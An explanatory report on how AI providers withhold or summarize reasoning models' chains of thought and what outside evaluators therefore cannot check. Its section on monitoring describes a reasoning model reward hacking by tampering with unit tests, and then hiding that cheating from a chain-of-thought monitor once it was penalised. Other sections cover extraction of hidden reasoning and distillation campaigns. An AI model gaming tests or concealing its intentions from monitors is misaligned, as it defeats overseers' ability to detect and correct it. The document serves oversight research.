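# What outside evaluators cannot check when AI providers summarize or withhold a model's reasoning

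## What is a chain of thought, and how much of it do providers show?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate working text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In this text it may restate the problem, try an approach, check a figure or abandon an approach that doesn't work. Because the chain of thought comes before the answer, the answer can depend on it, as the last line of a calculation depends on the lines above.

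In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis that briefly reviews current models, Yao (2026) describes the gain from a chain of thought as substantial on multi-step problems and as growing with the number of tokens the model uses. Recent training methods reward a correct final answer and let the model develop its own way of reasoning. The reward does not depend on whether the steps are sound or whether a person could follow them, which is one reason an outsider might want to examine them.

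A model's reasoning can be far longer than its answer. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and bills all of them at the rate for output. A sample usage record in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of them reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read at most 162. At the price in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $50 per million output tokens, the response would cost about six cents, including about five cents for reasoning the customer can't read. At the same price, a benchmark of 500 questions, with 20,000 reasoning tokens each, would cost $500 for the reasoning alone.

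*Thinking*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says as of November 2026 that customers are also charged for the full reasoning there, even if the response contains only a summary of it or none of it. Reasoning counts toward the limit on a response's length. If a model reaches that limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay for a response with no answer in it. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

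### What an outside evaluator works with

A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model, such as a nonprofit, a government institute, an academic group or a benchmark operator. Unless it has a special arrangement, it uses a closed model as any paying customer does, through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The evaluator's software, called the harness, sends a question and receives a response. If the task requires tools, the model's response contains a request such as "run this command". The harness runs the command, sends back the result and waits for the next response. It saves the exchange as a transcript, and the evaluator scores the outcome using an answer key, a test program or judgment.

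The evaluator has its own prompts, the answers, the tool calls, the tool results and a token count. The provider decides whether the evaluator also gets the reasoning.

Outside evaluators can partly control how much a model reasons, using the "effort" setting that both OpenAI and Anthropic offer. But on several of the newest models, evaluators can't turn reasoning off to see what the model does without it. OpenAI rejects requests to turn it off for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic rejects them for Claude Opus 5.5 and for its Fable and Mythos models, so every result from these models comes from a process with a hidden stage.

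An evaluator might instead ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer. That explanation is generated for a reader and does not necessarily match the chain of thought that preceded it. Anthropic warns that on six recent Claude models, an attempt to draw the internal reasoning into the answer can end in a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

Agents also produce text that is easy to mistake for a chain of thought. Between tool calls, a model may write visible remarks about what it has found and what it will do next. For its own models, Anthropic calls these remarks progress updates and describes them as notes for the person watching. It returns them in the same type of block as reasoning, so a block marked "thinking" may record no reasoning at all. If the evaluator has asked for summaries, Anthropic summarizes both the updates and the reasoning, and the evaluator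 cannot tell the two kinds of summary apart.

### The four forms of return

A provider can return the raw chain of thought, which is the text exactly as the model generated it. It can return a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a second model usually writes. It can return an encrypted reasoning block, which only the provider can read and which the customer sends back so that the model can continue from it. Or it can return none of the reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and it correctly answers 47. The table shows what the evaluator might receive before that answer.

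| Form of return | What the evaluator receives before "47" |
|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Multiples of 3 up to 100: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. Sum 53. Wait, 15 is in both lists, and 30. Multiples of 15: 6. So 53 − 6 = 47. Try it on 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, that's 7, and 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Fine. 47. |
| Reasoning summary | I counted the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5, then subtracted the numbers that belong to both groups. |
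| Encrypted reasoning block | Qm7xT0dPz4… and several hundred more characters of the same sort |
| Nothing | An empty field, or no field |

The score is the same in all four cases. Only the raw text contains the wrong total of 53, the correction and the small test that followed it. The summary is accurate, but an evaluator who saw only the summary would reasonably assume the model applied the right rule from the start.

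A redacted block looks like an encrypted one but has a different cause. The provider has made part of the reasoning unreadable, for instance because a safety filter flagged it. Anthropic gives these blocks their own type, "redacted_thinking", so the evaluator can tell that something in the reasoning triggered a safety measure, but not what. A test about dangerous chemistry might trigger one, and the redaction would then hide the part of the transcript the evaluator most wanted to read.

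Providers often combine the forms. A summary or an empty field may come with an encrypted copy of the full text. Even when OpenAI shows no reasoning text, it reports the number of reasoning tokens with every response. An evaluator can therefore see that a model used 300 tokens on one question and 30,000 on another, but not what the reasoning contained. An empty record can also mean that the model did no reasoning. In Anthropic's adaptive mode, the model may skip reasoning on a simple request, and the response then has no reasoning block.

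### From o1 to empty fields

OpenAI hid the reasoning from the start. When it released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary, and API customers got only the answer and a token count. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of R1 when it released the model in January 2025. It also made R1 an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware could run it and record every token. Anthropic also showed the raw reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and Google was showing the reasoning of its Gemini models.

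Within the year, Google and Anthropic both switched from showing reasoning to summarizing it, Google for Gemini and Anthropic for the Claude 4 models it launched in May 2025. Sonnet 3.7 continued to return its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide, as of October 2025, describes how a different model writes the summaries, which the reasoning model never receives. Anthropic said it summarized the reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI, which by then offered summaries for its o3 and o4-mini models, gave safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

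In 2026 standard responses began to omit even the summary. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview as a model that returns no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. By November this was the default for 14 of the 19 models in Anthropic's guide. The benefit Anthropic names is that the answer can start to arrive sooner if the server doesn't send a summary first.

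OpenAI takes the opposite approach with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, when other companies host them. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that run these models for others to return the raw chain of thought by default. It also says that its own hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being". OpenAI already has a convention for passing raw reasoning to customers, so not applying it to its main products is a policy choice.

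### What each provider returns now

| Provider | Default | On request | Raw chain of thought | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | No readable reasoning; a token count; an encrypted block if OpenAI does not store the response | A summary, for which OpenAI may first require verification | No | June and November 2026 |
| Anthropic | 14 models: an empty field with an encrypted copy. Five older models: a summary with an encrypted copy | A summary, or (in beta) progress updates alone | No | November 2026 |
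| Google, Gemini | No readable reasoning | A summary | No | 2025 |
| xAI, Grok | A summary and an encrypted block, once the request turns reasoning on | No further option known | No | August 2026 |
| Open-weight families (DeepSeek, GLM, gpt-oss and others) | The raw chain of thought | The customer can ask the host to leave it out | Yes | 2026 |

The defaults matter because a harness records only what the provider sends by default unless it requests more. If an evaluator runs a standard benchmark on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 without changing a setting, the transcript will contain no reasoning. The evaluator cannot get a summary of the original reasoning later by changing the setting and repeating the question, because the model would generate a new chain of thought and the summary would describe that one.

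A request for a summary of an OpenAI model's reasoning takes a parameter with three values. OpenAI explained in June 2026 that "concise" and "detailed" select different summarizers, while "auto" selects the most detailed one available for the model. Not every model supports every summarizer. Even "detailed" returns a summary rather than the full chain of thought. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is a paragraph with a heading. It includes a remark that the fact is well known and the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm.

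The encrypted block, by contrast, has become more automatic. In June, customers had to request it. By November, OpenAI was including it whenever it didn't store the exchange, either because the customer had turned storage off or because the customer's organization had a zero-retention agreement. The block lets the model continue its reasoning from one request to the next, but evaluators can't read it.

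OpenAI may also require a customer to verify its organization before it can get summaries from the latest reasoning models, a condition that none of the other rows has. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* provides for a check of the business, of a person's identity, or both. The identity check requires an original government-issued document from a country on OpenAI's list and, if OpenAI asks for it, a selfie. Student cards and company badges don't count. One person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result.

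For an established institute, verification means filling in a form. It is a bigger obstacle for a researcher whose country is not on the list. It is also a problem for an evaluator who doesn't want the provider to know who is testing, in case the provider treats recognized testers differently from other users. Such an evaluator can keep its existing access without verifying, but may have to do without summaries.

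These conditions don't apply to open-weight models, because evaluators can run them on their own. Evaluators who use a hosting company instead depend on that company's settings. OpenAI's request to companies that host gpt-oss is a convention, and a host could ignore it.

### The 55-model survey, and what Claude returns

The widest count of which models show their reasoning, and in what form, is in an appendix to *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026), a study of automated monitors that read an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. To find out which models expose any reasoning, Shiromani and Richter sent requests with reasoning switched on to 55 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one API for many companies' models. They sorted the models by what came back: the raw trace, a model-written summary, an encrypted block, or nothing.

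They put 35 of the 55 models in the raw class, which included all the open-weight reasoning families and only one closed family, Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok returned only a summary and an encrypted block. Models within each family they tested returned reasoning in the same form, so a customer who knows the provider can usually predict the form. Any Gemini models in the sample must have been among the other 20, since Claude was the only closed family in the raw class.

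The figure of 35 in 55, or 64%, gives equal weight to each model counted, on a marketplace with many small open-weight releases and a few very large closed ones. The survey has no data on how much of the world's use of reasoning models the figure covers, so it does not show that most reasoning is open to inspection.

The entry for Claude also conflicts with other work. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats the original reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as unavailable, and that of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 as observable. Anthropic's documentation shows which account is correct for each Claude model.

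| Claude models | Reasoning text by default | What a customer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | The full text | Nothing further needed |
| Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | A summary | The full text, in rare cases, through Anthropic's sales team |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 (November 2026) | A summary | No setting gives the raw text |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8; Opus, Sonnet, Fable and Mythos from version 5 on; Haiku 5.5 (November 2026) | None | A summary |

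Anthropic says that customers using its current models do not always get reasoning text, and that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought". This applies to every display setting and includes Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which are still listed. Sonnet 3.7, the only Claude model that returned its full reasoning, is no longer listed. Shiromani and Richter are therefore wrong to class Claude's reasoning as raw, and Luo and colleagues are right.

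The mistake is easy to make. OpenAI puts its summaries in a field named "summary", but Anthropic puts its summaries in a field named "thinking", next to a signature that holds the encrypted full text. Shiromani and Richter classified reasoning as raw based on the label OpenRouter puts on plain reasoning text. Most likely the label described the text's format, and they took it as evidence of where the text came from.

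Reading the text would not necessarily have corrected their mistake. Anthropic's sample summary, for a question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, consists of a brief note to use Euclid's algorithm, three lines of division with remainders, and the result, 21. It looks like the model's working, so someone who knew only OpenAI's chatty paragraph about Paris would take it for the raw text.

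How much reasoning Anthropic shows has varied across its models. When it launched the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing and that the rest were short enough to display in full. So a transcript from mid-2025 may contain original text for easy questions and condensed text for hard ones. Anthropic notes that on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the opening lines of a summary are more detailed than the rest. A reader who samples only the beginning will therefore overestimate how detailed the summary is. With Mythos Preview, condensing starts at the first token.

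The provider bills for the tokens the model generated, so an evaluator can check whether the visible reasoning is the raw chain of thought by counting the tokens in the reasoning and the answer and comparing the total with the number billed. If the number billed is several times larger, the visible reasoning is not the raw chain of thought. A matching count does not prove that it is, because a rewritten text could happen to be as long as the original.

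Once Claude is reclassified, the survey's raw group contains only open-weight families. The corrected number depends on how many of the 35 models were Claude models, which Shiromani and Richter do not report separately. The same correction applies to other research that quotes "Claude's reasoning" from ordinary API access. A quotation from Sonnet 3.7 can be the model's own text, but one from Claude 4 or a later model is usually another model's summary of that text, unless the researchers obtained the full output directly from Anthropic. Papers that rely on such quotations need to state which of the two they had.

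## Why do providers withhold the reasoning?

OpenAI explained why it hides o1's chain of thought in a short passage of the model's release announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI also said it did not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning text that it had not trained to follow its content rules. Most of the passage is about monitoring, and it mentions competitive advantage without elaborating.

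OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it was teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, to make up for some of them. This helps evaluators less than customers who want a good answer, because an evaluator may care most about the ideas that turned out to be useless. In the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, an answer that repeated only the useful ideas would leave out the wrong total of 53.

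### What a rival can learn from a trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors distill their models without permission.

In the usual method, the student receives a question and predicts the teacher's response one token at a time, and training makes each of the teacher's tokens more probable. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity that training minimizes, which in simplified notation is

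loss = −Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the response)

The sum has a term for every token of every response. If the teacher's response is just "47", the question contributes only one or two terms, and the student has to get from the question to the answer in one step. If the response includes the working, each token of the working adds a term. Training then also corrects the student on the intermediate steps, including the subtraction and the check. Predicting "33" immediately after "Multiples of 3 up to 100" is far easier to learn than predicting "47" from the question alone.

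Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training on a model's answers with training on its full reasoning. They used DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning anyone can read, and trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on its responses to 10,000 questions. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 21.6% after training on answers alone and 43.7% after training on full traces. Llama went from 16.6% to 17.2% with answers and 23.8% with traces. On a coding benchmark, however, Llama got worse with either kind of training. Still, the competitive worry is well founded, because a company that publishes its model's reasoning gives rivals much better training data than one that publishes only answers.

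Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese rivals: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed responses, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

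These are one company's findings about its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners corroborated this in some cases. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the counts.

Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem. It expects illicitly distilled models to lack the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons, and it argues that distillation lets foreign labs undermine the purpose of US export controls. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of defenses against distillation, notes that distilled models often lose the original model's safety training. So a provider can have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping traces from rivals.

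### How well does withholding protect against distillation?

Anthropic's account suggests that hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Anthropic had been summarizing its new models' reasoning since May 2025, and DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning, which it would have had little need to do if the API was already returning it. But MiniMax and Moonshot, which together made about 99% of the exchanges, mainly targeted coding, tool use and other agent work. A provider can't hide code and tool calls from the customers who pay for them.

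Rivals can also use summaries to train their own models, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected answers and reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for 10,000 questions, which cost $173.28. The typical summary was about 592 tokens long, roughly a quarter as long as the reasoning it described. They trained the same two student models directly on this material, and then on rebuilt traces, which are detailed reasoning that another model wrote to fit the answers. The table gives the students' scores in percent. MATH500 is a set of competition-level mathematics problems.

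| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Traces rebuilt from its summaries and answers | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| Traces rebuilt from its answers alone | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 |
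| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training Qwen directly on the summaries cost it most of its ability on both benchmarks. The student models learned far more from the rebuilt traces. Traces rebuilt with the summaries worked better than those rebuilt without them, so a summary does reveal something, but the difference was only a few points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the chain of thought does not stop capability theft. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion somewhat, because R1's free traces did about as well as the rebuilt traces for Qwen and better for Llama. A rival with access to R1 therefore had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini. The evidence for the conclusion is clearer where the researchers had only a much weaker open model. Qwen then reached 31.6% on JEEBench with rebuilt traces, against 19.7% with the weak model's own. The researchers did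 not distill a frontier model, and their student models were small, but the experiment does show that withholding the reasoning makes distillation harder without preventing it.

Researchers have also recovered hidden reasoning from closed models (*EchoCoT*, 2026; *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026), which weakens the claim that withholding the reasoning protects it.

Withholding reasoning hinders an honest evaluator more than a rival determined to distill the model, because a rebuilt trace is much less useful to the evaluator. The rival only needs text that improves its student model. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their traces match GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning, and that for training it doesn't matter. *RECAST* (2026), which describes another way to reconstruct reasoning from answers, does not claim that the result is the model's true hidden computation.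 *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) warns that a student's higher accuracy does not prove the original reasoning was recovered. An evaluator needs the original, because a trace written to fit a correct answer will tend to look sound even if the model guessed.

Measures against distillation can affect evaluators in other ways. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because distillers exploited these routes most often. Outside researchers use them too. Anthropic also looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow capability, and a benchmark run fits that description. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per fraudulent account, about the size of one run of a 500-question benchmark. Anthropic also treats coordination across hundreds of accounts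 as a sign of distillation, and evaluators' traffic would normally lack it, so a benchmark run would not necessarily lead to a ban.

### Publishing a trace that is hard to copy

Some researchers have tried to show the reasoning in a form that makes poor training material. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the teacher's traces for this purpose. They report that the rewriting lowered the accuracy of students trained on the text by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's own accuracy held steady or improved. They also planted watermarks, which are associations that a student learns from the traces. The provider can then test for these associations to show that copying took place, with almost no false alarms. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes omission and high-level summaries as restrictive and proposes a rewrite meant to keep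 the trace's information. This rewrite impaired students of up to 32 billion parameters.

A customer who wants an explanation might well prefer a rewritten trace to an empty field, but for an evaluator the rewritten trace could be worse, because an empty field doesn't mislead anyone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a method that alters the most important steps of a trace while keeping the text coherent, so that a distiller has trouble noticing. An evaluator would have the same trouble, and if it did find a bad step, it could not tell whether the model had made the error or the rewriting had added it. Zhang and colleagues also object that a distiller can ignore the altered text and work from the answers.

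### Content that the answer leaves out

A model may work through part of a dangerous procedure before refusing to describe it, or repeat a confidential record while deciding to keep it confidential. A customer who receives the reasoning would then see material that the model left out of its answer.

Leaks of private information are easier to measure. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people. Because these models show their reasoning, the study could count leaks there as well as in the answers. In the four model families that had a reasoning mode, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but none in the answer.

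With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B leaked personal data in 42% of its answers, down from 55% with it off. But 65% of its replies now contained a leak in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers, but it exposed records in half of its replies when the reasoning was included. The rate was much lower for the larger Gemma 4 model, at 3%. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference, so a provider can't rely on an instruction to keep that data out.

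*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* adds that visible reasoning can reveal how a model's safety and refusal mechanisms work. That information could help someone get past them.

The harm argument is strongest for chat products, where the person reading the reasoning may not already have the information in it. It is weaker for an API, because a business that puts customer records into a prompt already has them, and outsiders see them only if the business passes on the model's reasoning. An evaluator testing for leaks usually supplies the records itself and can use invented ones.

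Dangerous technical knowledge is different because the customer may not already have it. A provider could remove only the passages that a filter flags, as Anthropic does with its redacted blocks. That would keep much more of the record, but the filter might miss something.

If the provider will never show the reasoning to anyone, the leak rate in the answers is a fair measure of what users will encounter, and Olmo does well. But an evaluator who wants to find out what information the model has, or whether it avoids revealing a secret because of a robust rule or by luck, also needs the reasoning text that leaks, because the answers alone make the model look better than it is.

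### Keeping the reasoning useful to monitors

OpenAI argued for hiding its models' reasoning partly because it wanted to monitor that reasoning itself. A developer might check the reasoning for signs that a model is manipulating a user, but this works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If customers can see the reasoning, the developer has a motive to train it to look acceptable, for example by discouraging offensive remarks or speculation about breaking a rule. OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it. By hiding the chain of thought, OpenAI could leave it untrained without having to justify its contents to users.

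Six months later, OpenAI published an experiment that supports part of this argument. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received partly finished software and an instruction to make it pass all the unit tests, which are small programs that each check whether a piece of code works. It could earn the reward by finishing the software or by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

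The model often described the tampering openly in its reasoning. In one sample, it planned a function that would skip every test, then added it. Baker and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, as a monitor, and it caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

They then gave the model a lower reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and a flag from the monitor subtracts half a point. On a task the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns nothing, cheating after stating the plan in its reasoning earns 0.5, and cheating without stating it earns 1. Training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely, so it pushes the model toward cheating that leaves no sign in the reasoning.

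The model trained with the penalty cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without it. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model reasons about where a counter might be going up by mistake, never mentions cheating, and then replaces the test's check with a line that does nothing.

The monitor in this part of the experiment could read only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that such blatant tampering would not have worked if the monitor had also seen the actions. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how pressure affects the text, at least in coding tasks, but much weaker evidence of how often a complete monitoring system would fail.

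OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, and suggested that a separate model could summarize or clean up the text for users. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a similar industry norm in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). Under that norm, developers would prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal.

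Hiding the reasoning removes one motive for training it, but pressure can come from elsewhere. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that automated graders that helped set the reward had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. The raw reasoning of these models came under training pressure even though customers did not receive it. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, notes that Anthropic had also accidentally given graders access to the chain of thought in its own training runs. OpenAI presented evidence that monitorability had not suffered, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

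The developer's decision not to train the reasoning text is what protects it. Keeping the text secret makes that decision easier to keep to, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the developer trains the text anyway.

### User experience

OpenAI did not explain in 2024 what it meant by user experience, but it probably meant that raw reasoning is long and hard to follow. Ronacher (2026), a software developer who dislikes the withholding of reasoning, writes in *What Is Reasoning* that developers "have lamented this, but mostly have to accept it". He still agrees that open-weight models' traces can be long and confusing, and says this is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see.

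This is a good reason to hide the reasoning by default. A chat product can hide it behind a button, and an API can leave it out unless the customer asks, so the provider doesn't have to refuse customers who want it. OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning text, which suggests that OpenAI thinks at least some API customers can handle it.

Providers charge for the reasoning they withhold, which makes withholding it harder to justify on these grounds. A customer who pays for 20,000 tokens of reasoning cannot see whether the model used them to make progress or to repeat the same failed attempt. Because the customer never receives the tokens, it also cannot count them and has to accept the provider's figure.

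### Do the reasons apply to vetted evaluators?

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat providers' worries about rivals and dangerous content as legitimate. They therefore ask developers to share the raw chain of thought, on clear terms, only with qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside a developer. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has received raw reasoning from several developers under such terms.

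Most of the providers' reasons for withholding the reasoning do not apply to outside evaluators. An evaluator can sign an agreement not to train models on what it reads. If it tests for dangerous capabilities, it already handles dangerous content. Dealing with the length of the text is the evaluator's responsibility. The competitive reason still has some weight because the text could leak, and each additional copy makes a leak slightly more likely.

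The providers' own research on monitoring supports giving outside evaluators access to the reasoning. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Evaluators who can't see the reasoning have to use the less effective method. The training pressure that OpenAI worried about comes from showing the reasoning to the public, and letting an evaluator read it confidentially creates much less of that pressure.

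Sharing a model's reasoning with outside evaluators may still tempt the developer to train alarming passages out of it. If an evaluator publishes such a passage, the developer faces much the same embarrassment as if a customer had posted a screenshot. An agreement could restrict what the evaluator may quote, but readers would then have to take more of the evaluator's findings on trust.

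## How much of the reasoning survives in a summary?

Without a special agreement, an evaluator can get at most a summary of the reasoning from the large closed providers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governance tools, checked vendors' documentation in May 2026 and describes monitoring by OpenAI's customers as structurally limited for this reason. The extent of the limitation depends on what the summaries keep, which an evaluator can't measure without the raw text.

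### How a second model writes the summary

A second model, the summarizer, receives the chain of thought and the provider's instructions for shortening it. Claude's reasoning model never receives the summary, so it can't correct mistakes in it.

How much of the reasoning survives depends heavily on the summarizer's instructions, which outside evaluators can't see. A summarizer told to explain the approach to a customer would probably drop the dead ends, while one told to list every doubt would keep them. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's method for summarizing GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning is unknown, and that nobody outside the providers knows whether they design summaries to hinder distillation.

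Of the summaries studied, about 93% had bold headings and 97% were in the first person. The first person makes a summary easy to misread, because a sentence like "I checked the total" looks like the model's own report even though another model wrote it.

OpenAI also has more than one summarizer, and its models don't all support the same ones. If one model's summaries contain more doubts than another's, the difference may come from the models or only from the summarizers. A provider could also replace a summarizer between two runs of the same test, which might change the evaluator's transcripts even if the model's reasoning stayed the same.

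### Accurate summaries that mislead

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are typically about a quarter as long as the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that the hidden reasoning it recovered was more detailed than the providers' own summaries, although the researchers could not confirm that the recovered text was exact.

Length doesn't show which parts survived. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), which trains models to summarize their reasoning so that they can continue from the summary, has a more informative measure. It uses fixed rules to extract specific items, such as numbers, coordinates and moves in a puzzle, from both texts, and then calculates

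recall = items from the raw text that the summary keeps ÷ all items in the raw text

A separate check is whether the items in the summary agree with the raw text. In the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, the five totals in the main calculation are 33, 20, 53, 6 and 47. The summary describes counting two groups and subtracting the overlap but includes none of these totals, so its recall is 0 out of 5. Nothing in the summary conflicts with the raw text, but it can't be used to check the arithmetic. An evaluator of a closed model can't calculate either measure, because both require the raw text.

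Omissions can also change how the rest of the reasoning reads. If a summarizer shortened "probably 12, though I can't see why the second case works" to "the answer is 12", an evaluator would think the model was more certain than it was.

A provider that withholds reasoning because it can contain dangerous procedures or private records will also want the summarizer to leave those out. Unlike a redacted block, a filtered summary can seem complete. Suppose a model refuses a question about a toxic compound, and the summary reads "I considered how the compound is made and decided not to explain it." The summary doesn't show whether the reasoning contained two vague remarks or a full set of instructions, which an evaluator testing for dangerous knowledge needs to know.

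### Summaries that add something

A summarizer is a language model, so it can also add things that were not in the reasoning. The risk is greater when the reasoning is hard to read, because the summarizer has to either drop unclear phrases or interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute could generally follow the raw text but found more unclear phrases.

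An algebra problem Luo and colleagues gave to several models shows how a helpful summarizer could go wrong. Subtracting one equation from another gives (b − c)(a + b + c − 3) = 0. In the working they obtained from Astra, the next words are "so sum3", meaning that a + b + c = 3. This follows only if b and c differ, a condition that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote down but Astra did not.

A summarizer might turn Astra's line into "since b and c differ, the three numbers add up to 3". That would be better mathematics than the original, and the evaluator would credit Astra with checking that b and c differ, which it may never have done.

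### When the summary doesn't arrive

The UK AI Security Institute also found, in results OpenAI published in the card, that the user API did not consistently provide summaries. On long runs of simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% were missing. The institute had intended to monitor its cyber evaluations by reading summaries, and it warned that the gaps could undermine this if they continued after release. The 80% figure is the worst case it saw, and it gave no average or cause for the gaps.

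Suppose that an agent makes one telling remark in its reasoning during such a run, for instance that it is about to attack a server outside the test. The evaluator will see the remark only if the summary for that step arrives and the summarizer kept the remark. If 80% of summaries are missing at random, and a summary keeps a remark of this kind half the time, the probability is

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The evaluator would miss the remark nine times out of ten. The figure of one half is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. An agent that keeps returning to its plan is easier to catch than one that mentions it once and then carries it out. If each remark has an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching the evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n remarks, which is 41% for five remarks and 65% for ten.

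"Missing at random" means that a summary is equally likely to be missing whatever the step contains. This may not hold, because a safety filter might block summaries of specifically the steps where the agent discusses an attack. If 95% of those summaries were missing, the probability would fall to 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40.

The true probability could also be higher, because some steps may have had no reasoning to summarize. OpenAI found that Astra produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. A missing summary loses nothing when the step had no reasoning. If half of the steps with substantial reasoning had summaries, the probability would rise to 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four.

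The evaluator can partly check whether summaries are missing, because OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with every response. A response without a summary is missing reasoning only if that number is above zero. An evaluator could publish the share of steps that have reasoning but no summary, and check whether those steps cluster late in a run or around particular actions. This wouldn't recover the missing text, but it would help readers judge how much weight to give a statement such as "we found no suspicious reasoning".

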